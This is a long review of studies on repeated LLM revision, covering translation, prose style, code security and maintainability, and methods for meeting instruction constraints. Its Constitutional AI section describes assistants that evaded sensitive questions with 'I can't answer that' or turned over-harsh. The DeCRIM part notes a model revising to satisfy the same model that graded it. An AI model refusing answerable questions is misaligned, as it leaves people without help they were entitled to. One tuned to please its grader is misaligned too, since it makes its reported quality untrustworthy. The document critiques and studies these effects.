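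Professional translators marked the errors in more than a million words translated by four of the models. The table shows how many points each score changed after revision with the plain request.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +7.8 |
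| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | +5.6 |

(The overall score counts all errors together and is not an average of the other three.)

Fluency, style and terminology improved for every model, but accuracy, which covers mistranslations, omissions and additions, fell slightly for three of the four. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had the least accurate first drafts and so the most to repair. For the other three models, whose first drafts already scored around 90 for fluency, the translators found larger gains in style and terminology than in fluency, although Tan and colleagues emphasise fluency.

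In a second test, translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first and final versions of 102 passages without knowing which was which. For fluency, they preferred the revision in 76.5% of cases and the original in 2.0%, with the rest tied. For accuracy, the figures were 50.0% and 15.7%, but the result depended on the language. Leaving out ties, they preferred the revision for accuracy in 37 of 40 comparisons in Spanish but only 14 of 27 in German. Revision therefore did not clearly damage accuracy, but it improved accuracy much less reliably than fluency.

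These results are better than those of the older translation loop in *Pride and Prejudice*. That loop made the text more fluent, but a human rater found no gain in quality.

Revision does not have to reduce accuracy. When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3 to concentrate on accuracy, an automatic judge's scores rose by 1.0 for accuracy and 1.3 for fluency. The plain request lowered accuracy by 0.2 and raised fluency by 2.6, but it produced a larger overall gain (3.6 points against 2.3). When the model revised without seeing the source text, fluency still rose by 2.0 but accuracy fell by 3.8. Much of the improvement in fluency evidently comes from polishing the new text, which a model can do without checking what the original means.

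### The pull of the reviser's own habits

Tan and colleagues argue that a model's revision moves a translation towards the kind of text that the model itself prefers, while the existing draft holds it back. They offer four pieces of evidence, and some are stronger than others:

- **Swapping revisers.** DeepSeek-V3's translations scored 85.7 with the automatic judge. One revision by the weaker Qwen2.5-14B cut that to 75.9. In the other direction, one revision by DeepSeek-V3 raised Qwen's translations from 64.8 to 83.1. Each reviser pulled the draft towards its own level, although a reviser that tried to fix errors and did it badly would also have harmed a good draft.
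- **Where the edits fell.** The words that DeepSeek-V3 changed were no more likely than the others to be ones it had been unsure about when it wrote them. This counts against targeted repair, but a model can be confident and wrong.
- **Probabilities.** After four rounds, each token of DeepSeek-V3's revised text was on average about 6% more probable to the model as ordinary writing, but about 16% less probable as a translation of the source. The second figure is weak evidence. The first draft consisted of the words that the model had found most probable given the source, so almost any edit would lower it.
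- **A narrower spread.** When DeepSeek-V3 revised 16 different translations of the same document, their scores moved closer together. Good repairs would have that effect too, because the worst drafts have the most to fix.

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style before and after. Each feature moved in the same direction with all three models. The rewritten stories had fewer contractions, function words such as "the" and "of", and first-person pronouns. They also had longer words, more punctuation and a more varied vocabulary. This happened whether the prompt used the word "improve" or just "rewrite".

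A request to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller on average but did not reverse them. Van Nuenen chose the 13 features from earlier research on style, so other features of a text might not shift in the same way. Much of the change that remained despite the request was surely avoidable, since a model can improve a story without removing its contractions.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The essays were written in 2021, and each came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku were given the same drafts and comments. On a numerical measure of meaning, the students' revisions made small changes in many directions, while the models' revisions made larger changes in a common direction, even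 when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

In one essay, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion. The edit reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supported the conclusion. The expert's comments may have encouraged a larger rewrite, but the original clause had no grammatical error.

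### Shorter texts and time per word

Cutting a text can save readers time, but each remaining word may take longer to read. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles in its own words without leaving out anything substantial. They then estimated reading times with a program trained on recordings of people's eye movements.

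| Average per article | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |

The more the model shortened an article, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise. The correlation between the change in word count and the change in time per word was −0.458, where −1 would mean that ranking the articles by one change gives the exact reverse of ranking them by the other.

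This does not show that shortening makes words slower to read. No one told GPT-5.6 Terra to shorten the articles or set how much it should cut from each, so something about the articles may have affected both figures. A wordy original, for instance, might lead to both heavier cuts and a denser style. An experiment could settle this by asking the model for versions of the same article at several lengths.

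Part of the relationship also follows from how the measures are calculated. Suppose that 50 words of a 100-word text take 150 milliseconds each to read and the other 50 take 300, for an average of 225. Deleting ten of the quick words raises the average to 233, although the remaining words are as easy as before and the total falls from 22.5 seconds to 21. An editor who removes "of the" and "that" will also raise the time per word. Deletion is probably not the whole explanation, because the rewrites also used longer and rarer words, which a model could avoid.

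Nobody timed readers on these articles, so the reading times are a program's predictions. On texts with measured reading times, the program was off by an average of 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the 3.5-millisecond difference it predicted between originals and rewrites. Random errors would largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but a consistent error in how the program handles a model's style would not. The predicted total reading time, which matters more to someone who just wants to finish the article, fell slightly.

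### Harmlessness and helpfulness in Constitutional AI

An early example of scoring successive revisions on separate scales comes from AI safety. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. People wrote some of these prompts and another model wrote the rest. The model criticised its answer according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and rewrote it. It did this four times, and the researchers trained a new model on the revised answers.

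Bai and colleagues scored each version with preference models, which are trained on people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer. The harmlessness score and a combined score for harmlessness and helpfulness rose with every revision, but the score for helpfulness alone fell. Most of the visible improvement came in the first revision. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, skipping them made little difference to harmlessness. Bai and colleagues also warn that preference scores become less reliable at high values.

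Part of this trade-off was unavoidable, because an answer can't both supply working instructions for breaking into a network and withhold them, and supplying them scores higher on pure helpfulness. But many sensitive questions have answers that are both safe and useful. An assistant that responds to all of them with "I can't answer that" is less helpful without being any safer. Bai's team had seen their earlier assistants do this, because the people rating them had rewarded evasive answers.

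To address this tension, they mixed the revised answers with ordinary helpful ones in the training data, so that the new model would not learn from revisions alone. They then added a round of reinforcement learning in which a model judged harmlessness and humans judged helpfulness. The resulting assistant was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human feedback for both, and it almost never evaded a question. The comparison somewhat favours the new assistant, because the new raters had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older training data had rewarded evasion.

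With too much of this training, the assistant became too harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

Anthropic (2023), where the team worked, later described the method as reducing the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness by making assistants less evasive. Some tension remains. A refusal with an explanation is more useful than one without, but it still doesn't help the person who wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi do so.

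## Repeated revision of code: working, secure and maintainable

Code is a useful test of revision because researchers can measure several of its qualities separately after every round. Test cases show whether a program works. A security scanner searches the code for known weaknesses without running it and gives a rough count of vulnerabilities. Formulas based on branches and repeated lines indicate how hard the program would be to change.

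Code that works is not always secure or maintainable. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested the leading models of October 2026 on SusVibes, a set of programming tasks with separate tests for function and security. Each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

Tests can also miss errors that a repair introduces. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a faulty program that decoded messages from a device. The correct repair was a single check that at least two bytes remained before the program read a status code. A model added six checks instead. When a message was cut short, one of these checks made the program skip the time field and then read part of the time as the status. All the tests passed because none covered an incomplete message.

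### Ten rounds of improvements

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten C and Java programs using four kinds of prompt, which asked for faster code, new features, better security or an unspecified improvement. Each program went through ten rounds with each kind of prompt, producing 400 versions. The team looked for vulnerabilities with scanners and manual review.

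After five rounds of revision, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. Even when the model was asked to improve security, only 27% of rounds produced a net gain.

Both figures are hard to interpret. The 37.6% appears only in the abstract, without a table of counts. Kadam describes the original programs as secure. If they had no critical vulnerabilities, the increase must be measured from a later version, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. A security prompt also has nothing to fix in a secure program, so a round could produce a net gain only after an earlier one had introduced vulnerabilities. Many of the other 73% of rounds may have made no difference.

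The experiment had no human comparison either. Human programmers might also have added vulnerabilities over ten rounds of the same requests, because new features add code and more code means more chances to make a mistake. The team also did not repeat the checks on unchanged programs. A scanner will normally give the same result for the same file, but a human reviewer may not.

Scanners are also unreliable. Kadam cites a test in which the scanner Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL, another scanner, flagged 9% to 17%. In a different test, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed. A revision can therefore change the number of warnings without changing the risk.

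Using a scanner to decide which revisions to keep can even make security worse. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) cites a later experiment in which 43.7% of GPT-4o's revision chains had more vulnerabilities than the original program. When the loop accepted only revisions that passed a scanner, the rate of hidden security damage rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the scanner's rules did not detect the removal of defensive code, such as a check on user input.

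### Repairing infrastructure code

Agyekum and Santos studied infrastructure code, which tells a cloud provider what servers, storage and access rights to set up. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote this code for 458 requests. One program checked whether each version was valid, and a scanner called Checkov tested it against security rules, such as encrypting stored data. The model then received the errors and tried to repair them, up to five times.

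The request stayed the same throughout, so new requirements can't explain any damage. The experiment produced 5,968 runs across different prompts and settings, including 4,440 revisions with scanner results both before and after.

| Repairs so far | Versions scanned | Average share of security checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,649 | 73.2% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% |
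| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% |

Security improved on average, but some revisions failed checks that the previous version had passed. Earlier studies of infrastructure code could not show these regressions because they reported only the best result so far, which can never fall.

How much broke depends heavily on the definition. One check can apply to several parts of the same file, such as two storage areas. Agyekum and Santos therefore counted in two ways:

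- **Inclusive count:** a check breaks if any part passed it before the revision and any part fails it afterwards.
- **Strict count:** a check breaks only if every part it applies to passed before and every part fails afterwards.

| Result | Inclusive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one broken check | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Revisions with at least one broken check | 24.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini runs with security documentation in the prompt | 1.9% to 4.7% | 0% |
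| Mistral runs with security documentation in the prompt | 32.6% to 41.2% | 0% |

(The ranges cover three settings for how random the model's word choice is.)

The inclusive count is too high. If a file has one encrypted and one unencrypted storage area, and the revision changes neither, this count still includes the encryption check as broken. The strict count is too low because it leaves out a revision that removes encryption from nine of ten storage areas. Neither count includes a check that disappears because the revision deleted the part it applied to.

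The percentages of runs also include many runs that could not have shown a break, because the loop never produced two scanned versions in a row. Only 4,440 revisions were suitable, so at most 4,440 runs could have shown one. Among those runs, the rate is at least 18.5% on the inclusive count and at least 4.4% on the strict one.

The gap between the two models is just as uncertain. Mistral looks far worse on the inclusive count, but neither model broke any checks on the strict count when it had the documentation. Mistral typically changed 32 lines per revision, while Gemini changed 8, so Mistral may have rewritten more of the file and created more parts with mixed results. About 5% of runs without the documentation had a strict break, but the records don't show which model wrote the code in those runs.

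Larger rewrites were generally riskier. On the inclusive count, revisions with a broken check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the rest. The model had added, removed or renamed whole sections of the file in 79% of the revisions with a broken check. This resembles the pattern in research reports, where the agent that kept the most text also lost the least content. The size of the rewrite may not have caused the damage, however, since harder repairs may require larger changes.

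Of the checks that broke on the inclusive count, 36.6% passed again later, usually in the next round. Agyekum and Santos also report that 28.5% of runs had a check that switched back and forth between pass and fail. Such a check must go from pass to fail at least once, so this share should be no higher than the share of runs with any broken check, but it is more than twice as high. The two shares were presumably counted differently, so the 28.5% figure needs caution.

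Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three repairs, because the average hardly improves after that. The small drop in the fifth round is weaker evidence of damage than it seems, because a run ended once its code passed every check. Each average therefore covers a different set of files, and the last average covers mostly difficult cases.

Their models date from 2024, and they note that newer ones might make smaller changes. They also describe their 13.8% as lower than the 37.6% in the GPT-4o study, but the two figures can't be compared, because 13.8% is the share of runs with at least one broken check and 37.6% is the growth in the number of vulnerabilities.

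### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents perform when they must repeatedly extend their own code. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It must then add JavaScript and C++ support, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. At each stage the agent sees the new specification and its existing code, but not the tests or the earlier conversation.

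Two measures track the quality of the code. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. *Erosion* measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

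Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which gives the function a weight of 160. The program also has ten small functions with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines, each with a weight of 8. Erosion is then 160 ÷ 240, or about 0.67. Adding a feature to the large function raises erosion, while putting the feature in new small functions lowers it.

The decline was fairly consistent across the 15 models. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which a short helper function could have replaced.

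Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents with 473 open-source Python projects:

| Measure | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Better prompts improved the code but usually did not stop its quality from declining. One prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid, and another made the agent write a plan first. With GPT-5.5, the list cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Across the models tested with these prompts, quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish when it was given the list.

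The cleaner code was also correct less often. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 29 of the 196 stages with the plain prompt, but at only 18 with the list and 16 with the plan. These numbers are small, so chance may account for part of the difference. GPT-5.3 Codex did not lose correctness with the list, so the trade-off was not inevitable.

### New features or revision itself?

Each stage of SlopCodeBench adds a requirement, so the decline could come from the new features, from repeated revision or from both. New features need more code, but that alone doesn't force erosion to rise, because erosion is a share of the total and the new code can go into small functions. Some features, though, make existing functions more complicated, whoever writes them.

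The open-source projects are only a rough control. Each stage adds a whole feature, whereas a saved change to an open-source project may be tiny. Orlanski and colleagues also sampled at most 30 changes from each project, so a long stretch of its history can separate one sampled change from the next. Many of the projects were already mature, while the agents started with no code.

The main experiments in *SlopCodeBench* do not include two useful comparisons. In one, an agent would write the program from the final specification in one go, which would show how much complexity the full set of features needs. In the other, an agent would repeatedly revise a finished program without adding features, which would show the effect of revision alone.

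GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the newest stage 28.1% of the time, but it passed those and all the earlier tests only 14.8% of the time. So in almost half of the cases where the new feature worked, at least one older test failed. Some of those failures probably came from new damage, but others may have come from faults that the agent had never fixed.

The infrastructure study separates the two causes better because its requests never changed. It shows that revision alone can break security checks, although average security improved. No equally clean evidence shows that revision alone makes code more complicated.

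### Critics that find faults in correct programs

A revision loop can also break a program that already works. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) tested Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The loop did not reliably increase the share of correct programs and often reduced it. The critic reported faults in working programs, and the reviser then introduced errors.

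This happened even when the same model wrote and criticised the program. Using a smaller model as the critic was supposed to save money, but it made the problem worse and raised the total cost because its criticisms led to more rounds of revision.

Kadam had better results with Self-Refine on the same benchmark. The share of correct programs rose from 69.9% to 78.9% for Gemma 4 31B. It also rose for two other open models, but by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. Kadam's main comparison allowed four calls to the model, enough for a first draft and one full round of criticism and revision. A longer loop would give the critic more chances to wrongly fault a correct program. On contest problems published after the models' training, Self-Refine made no measurable difference for any of the four models tested.

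Error messages from running the program are a safer source of feedback. A program that runs correctly produces none, so nothing prompts the model to change it. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five attempts at short Python problems and returned the error messages between attempts. Pass rates improved for all seven.

### Revision against extra attempts

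A revision loop calls a model several times, and the same number of calls could produce several independent programs. Comparing the revised program with a single first attempt therefore unfairly favors revision. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code and then tested ten methods, matching the number of calls. Only 70 of the studies had measured any quality besides correctness and the quality their method was meant to improve.

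The main alternative to revision was "best of four". The model wrote four programs, and a ranking program discarded those that failed the examples in the task and picked the remaining one with the fewest scanner warnings. Another method, the scanner loop, returned up to three warnings per round to the model and kept a revision only if the revised program passed the visible tests and had fewer warnings. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5.

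| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Programs with a security warning | Programs that worked and were secure | Repository tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.4 | 42.7% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Self-Refine | 20.5 | 38.1% | 71.7% | 68.5% |
| Scanner loop | 7.8 | 13.8% | 79.9% | 66.2% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 31.2% | 78.2% | 71.9% |

(The columns use different sets of tasks. The fourth relies on tests instead of scanner warnings, and the last comes from DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in real software projects.)

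The scanner loop's effect on its own warnings held up well. It removed more than 60% of the maintainability warnings on each of the four main models. But the code was not clearly better in other ways. A language model judging readability and maintainability rated it below the best-of-four code on all four models, and human raters found no measurable difference. (The human raters were Kadam and colleagues from the same company, who did not know which method had produced the code.)

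In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed a scanner's checks. Fewer warnings help a team that must meet that scanner's rules, but they don't guarantee better code.

Self-Refine's reported advantage mostly disappeared. Self-Refine slightly reduced maintainability warnings compared with one attempt, but best of four left 4.2 to 5.4 fewer per 1,000 lines on every model. Best of four had an advantage here because its ranking program selected for few warnings. On measures the ranking program did not use, Self-Refine beat best of four in only one of 16 comparisons.

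Kadam did not repeat the ten-round security experiment, so the 37.6% rise remains untested. The closest evidence is that Self-Refine did not measurably reduce the share of programs that were both working and secure for any of the four models. This result is reassuring for a short loop but provides little evidence about ten rounds.

Some losses of correctness also disappeared on newer problems. The scanner loop lowered Opus 5.5's success rate from 96.4% to 90.2% on HumanEval+, an older set of programming problems, but none of the methods made a measurable difference on contest problems from after July 2026. The models may have seen the older problems in training. A starting success rate of 96% also makes a loss more likely, as the two-rate formula predicts.

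In a broader comparison, Kadam tested 66 published methods on Gemma 4 31B. By point estimates, 51 did better than a single attempt. Only one was measurably better than best-of-several sampling at its main goal, which is about as many as chance alone would produce, and 22 were measurably worse. Among 29 security methods, 23 produced fewer scanner warnings than sampling, but only 6 produced more programs that were both working and secure.

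### Results with the newest agents

Kadam also tried these methods on DeepSWE with the latest agents. Each agent made up to four complete attempts, with different feedback between them.

| Model | One attempt | Self-Refine | Separate reviewer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 68.5% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.6% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.4% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 80.3% |

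Self-Refine made almost no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 lost 6.7 points, which is barely a measurable loss because the margin of error was about the same size. With all three models, adding a reviewer in a separate conversation did slightly better than a single attempt, but gains of 1.4 to 3.7 points on 113 tasks could easily be due to chance.

Stronger agents seem to write better-structured code. Across 13 models, those that solved more tasks on DeepSWE had much less erosion on SlopCodeBench, with a correlation of −0.97. Three of the models were far weaker than the rest, so the correlation would probably be weaker among leading models alone. The correlation also concerns the amount of erosion, so it doesn't show whether the newest agents' code declines more slowly as they keep adding to it.

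## Which methods keep earlier gains while fixing what remains

Methods for keeping revisions from breaking constraints the draft already met can be applied before the first draft, during the edit, when the loop accepts or rejects a revision, or in the model's training. A good method lowers the break rate without preventing too many repairs. Most studies of these methods report only how many constraints the final text meets, and that number can rise even if revisions break constraints as often as before.

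### Checking the draft against a list

*LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called "decompose, critique and refine". A model first splits the instruction into a list of separate constraints, and a critic checks the response against each one. If the response fails any of them, the original model rewrites it using the critic's report. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

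They tried this with Mistral 7B on IFEval and on 302 requests that real people had sent to AI assistants. The table gives joint success as a percentage of requests.

| Who listed the constraints | Who checked them | Real requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision, only a reminder to follow all constraints | – | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| No list (Self-Refine) | Mistral | 77.2 | 59.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
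| Mistral | Mistral with training as a critic | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| People | Mistral with training as a critic | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| People | GPT-4-Turbo (real requests) or a checker (IFEval) | 93.7 | 80.4 |

A list of constraints did not help when Mistral had to write the list and check its responses against it without outside help. On the real requests, the share of responses that met every constraint fell by 1.6 points, although the share of individual constraints met rose by 0.3 points. The revisions probably fixed some violations in responses that still had others and introduced violations in responses that had none, but Ferraz and colleagues did not count either kind of change.

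Better critics produced much better results. But the 93.7% is inflated, because GPT-4-Turbo also graded the real requests, so the model was revising to satisfy its own grader. Each row also shows the best of up to ten rounds, and a user would not know in advance which round that would be.

Meeting more constraints sometimes made the response worse in other ways. A separate judge compared the original and final versions of the responses that were revised. On IFEval, even with the checker's reports, it rated the original better in 30.6% of cases and the revision better in 20.4%. On the real requests, with GPT-4-Turbo's reports, it rated the revision better in 33.3% of cases and the original better in 22.2%. Ferraz and colleagues attribute the IFEval result to its harder constraints, some of which they consider unachievable.

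### Planning before the first draft

According to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, DeCRIM's repairs often break a constraint that competes with the repaired one. Their method, Constraint Relationship Graph Completion (CRGC), looks for competing constraints before the model writes its real answer:

1. A model splits the instruction into constraints.
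2. The model writes 11 trial answers, and programs and a judge score each one on every constraint.
3. For each pair of constraints, CRGC calculates how much meeting constraint A lowers the score on constraint B: (average score on B − average score on B when A is met) ÷ average score on B.
4. An algorithm connects the task and all the constraints in a tree, choosing the links with the lowest total cost.
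5. If a link's cost is above 0.3, the two constraints interfere. A model then writes a "bridge constraint", an extra instruction that helps to meet both. Constraints that hardly affect each other (a cost between −0.3 and 0.3) also get a bridge, so that the model does not overlook one of them.
6. The model answers the original instruction with the bridges added.

In the kettle example, suppose 80% of the trial texts state the weight, but only 40% of the texts within 120 words do. The relative drop is (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, so the two constraints interfere. A useful instruction for meeting both would be "put all the measurements in one sentence". These estimates are rough because, with 11 trials, an average may rest on three or four texts.

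Zhao and colleagues compared CRGC with their own version of DeCRIM on three sets of instructions, using GPT-4o.

| Result | Single answer | DeCRIM | CRGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints met, IFEval | 78.9% | 86.2% | 88.7% |
| Constraints met, ComplexBench | 66.7% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Constraints met, FollowBench | 73.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Conflicts between constraints resolved | 28.5–41.2% | 54.2–68.4% | 73.9–84.6% |
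| Average turns | 1 | 3.85–4.20 | 1.15–1.28 |

CRGC's lead was only about three points overall but 16 to 20 points on conflicting constraints, where one would expect planning to help. That fits the claim that DeCRIM's repairs broke competing constraints, but the comparison covers only final results and doesn't count how many constraints DeCRIM broke during its repairs.

On IFEval, the bridges accounted for 4.2 of the 9.8 points that CRGC gained over a single answer, and CRGC still met 84.5% of the constraints without them. Planning did not seem to make the answers less useful, since three linguists who rated 200 responses found CRGC's slightly more helpful.

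The token counts come from a different comparison, between CRGC and ordinary prompting methods that received a list of failed constraints after each attempt. On instructions with many conflicts, CRGC used 37% more tokens in the first turn but 67% fewer in total, because it needed 1.2 turns on average instead of 4.8. Zhao and colleagues compare CRGC with DeCRIM only on the number of turns, so the 67% reduction does not apply to DeCRIM.

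Eleven trial answers should cost about 11 times as much as one, so CRGC's extra 37% can't cover them unless it reuses the results for many requests. A system with 11 scored answers could also simply return the best one, but the main comparisons leave out this obvious baseline.

DeCRIM's average of about four turns is also surprisingly high. In the original experiments, only about 25% of responses needed revision. Even if all of those had used the six permitted attempts and the rest had stopped after one, the average would be 2.25. Zhao and colleagues may have counted critiques as turns, or their critic may have rejected far more drafts.

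### Editing only the parts that failed

A loop can also limit how much text each revision can change. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, reports that rewriting a whole response often broke constraints the response had already met, but gives no count. Park's method, Re5, first looks for structural faults such as repeated phrases. It then checks each constraint with a separate prompt, using a program to measure length, and asks the model to change only the parts that failed.

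Park ran Re5 on 30,000 instructions with Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini, judging general quality, preferred the revised response 64.2% of the time. This comparison covered only the 11,686 cases in which Re5's own score had risen, so it does not show how often revision did harm. Re5's gain on IFEval, from 61.7% to 64.3%, was measured on a model that Park trained on those successful revisions, not on the revision loop itself.

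The strongest result supports checking each constraint separately. When one prompt checked all the constraints, the share of evaluations that produced usable scores fell from 97.3% to 52.7%. The revised responses also lost their advantage, as their win rate fell from 65.8% to 48.1% when the judge considered both quality and the instructions.

Park did not run the same comparison for local edits, so Re5's results don't show how much those edits contributed. The research agents provide better evidence, since a plan of local edits nearly halved the share of criteria that their revisions broke.

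Local edits protect some criteria better than others. If a model changes only the sentence about the kettle's power, the guarantee in the next sentence stays intact, but the text may now exceed the word limit. A loop that edits locally therefore needs to recheck total length, banned words and other constraints that apply to the whole text after every change.

### One criterion at a time or all together

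A model can correct several faults in a single revision or in separate ones. *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback* (Ramji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses separate revisions. Its method, ProMiSe, improves answers to questions about a document according to three principles: specificity, faithfulness to the document and relevance to the conversation. In each round, the model writes three new versions of the current answer, each aimed at one principle. The method then uses automatic scores to select the best version, which replaces the current answer only if it wins a weighted vote.

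The fullest setting used four scores. Three measured overlapping words, and the fourth, for factual consistency, estimated whether the document supported the answer. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 preferred the final answers to the first ones whichever way Ramji and colleagues combined the scores. But a weighted vote can accept an answer that gains on one score and loses on another. Among 491 Flan-T5-XXL answers for which at least one overlap score rose, the factual-consistency score fell in 277, or 56%.

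On the same dataset, Llama 2 13B's answers also grew from 38.6 to 42.6 words, although the human-written answers averaged 15.6. One of the scores measures how much of the document's wording appears in the answer, so longer answers tend to score higher on it. Ramji and colleagues did not test a version that worked on all three principles at once, so ProMiSe's gains don't show that working on them separately is better.

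*When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) did compare separate and joint feedback, although it revised a judge model's instructions instead of a text for readers. The judge scored news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. Over 12 rounds, a larger model compared those scores with human ones, wrote critiques of the judge's instructions, known as "textual gradients", and used them to rewrite the instructions.

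Critiques that covered a single criterion averaged 9.0 out of 10 for specificity, compared with 3.7 for critiques that had to cover all four. Some of that gap may come from the scale, which reserves a 10 for critiques that address exactly one criterion. Still, a critique that says "make the criteria clearer" is less useful than one that points to a fault in the definition of coherence.

Separate critiques for each criterion hardly improved the judge, though, when the criteria still shared one prompt. Darshan and Divekar then took the best instruction they had found for each criterion and put all four in one prompt. The judge's average correlation with human scores was 0.232, lower than the 0.285 for the original prompt, which just asked for a rating from 1 to 5. They suspect that the longest instructions drew attention away from the others, since the fluency instruction had grown to about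 800 words and the relevance instruction had only about four.

Joint feedback looked better with the research agents, which broke less when they received more requests at once. This may be because finding faults and fixing them are different jobs. The research agents received a list of requests, each about one gap, and rewrote the report once. In the joint critiques, one model had to find and describe problems with all four criteria together. It may work best to check each criterion separately, combine the results in one list and revise once. Park's experiment supports separate checks, and the research agents' results support a single revision.

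Nobody has tested that whole procedure against the alternatives on the same texts, and one result counts against it. When Darshan and Divekar combined separate critiques in a single rewrite and accepted every new prompt, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh round. Long instructions for a judge may respond to revision differently from an essay or a report, but this explanation is a guess.

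### Vague and targeted feedback over twelve turns

Feedback can also differ in how clearly it states a goal. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B write an answer and then revise it 11 times. They used 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. In some runs they repeated a vague request such as "improve it", and in others they asked for something specific, such as more novelty, faster code or more detail in each step of a proof.

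Targeted feedback generally improved the quality it named, but sometimes made others much worse. Requests for novelty made ideas more original at first but less feasible over time. When Claude had to make its code faster, a judge's score for whether the solution suited the size of the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10. Requests for readable code had a milder effect, raising GPT-OSS-20B's readability score from 8.6 to 9.1.

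With both kinds of feedback, pass rates peaked at the first turn and often approached 0% by the fourth. When Claude was asked for speed, its pass rate started at 90% and still followed this pattern. With vague feedback, Claude's programs also grew to more than 40 times their original length.

Much of this damage may have occurred because the model saw only its previous answer and the new instruction at each turn, not the original task. A model that revises a program without knowing what the program should do can easily remove something essential. The experiment therefore gives good reason to repeat the full task description in every round, but it is a poor test of how much targeted wording helps when the model has that description.

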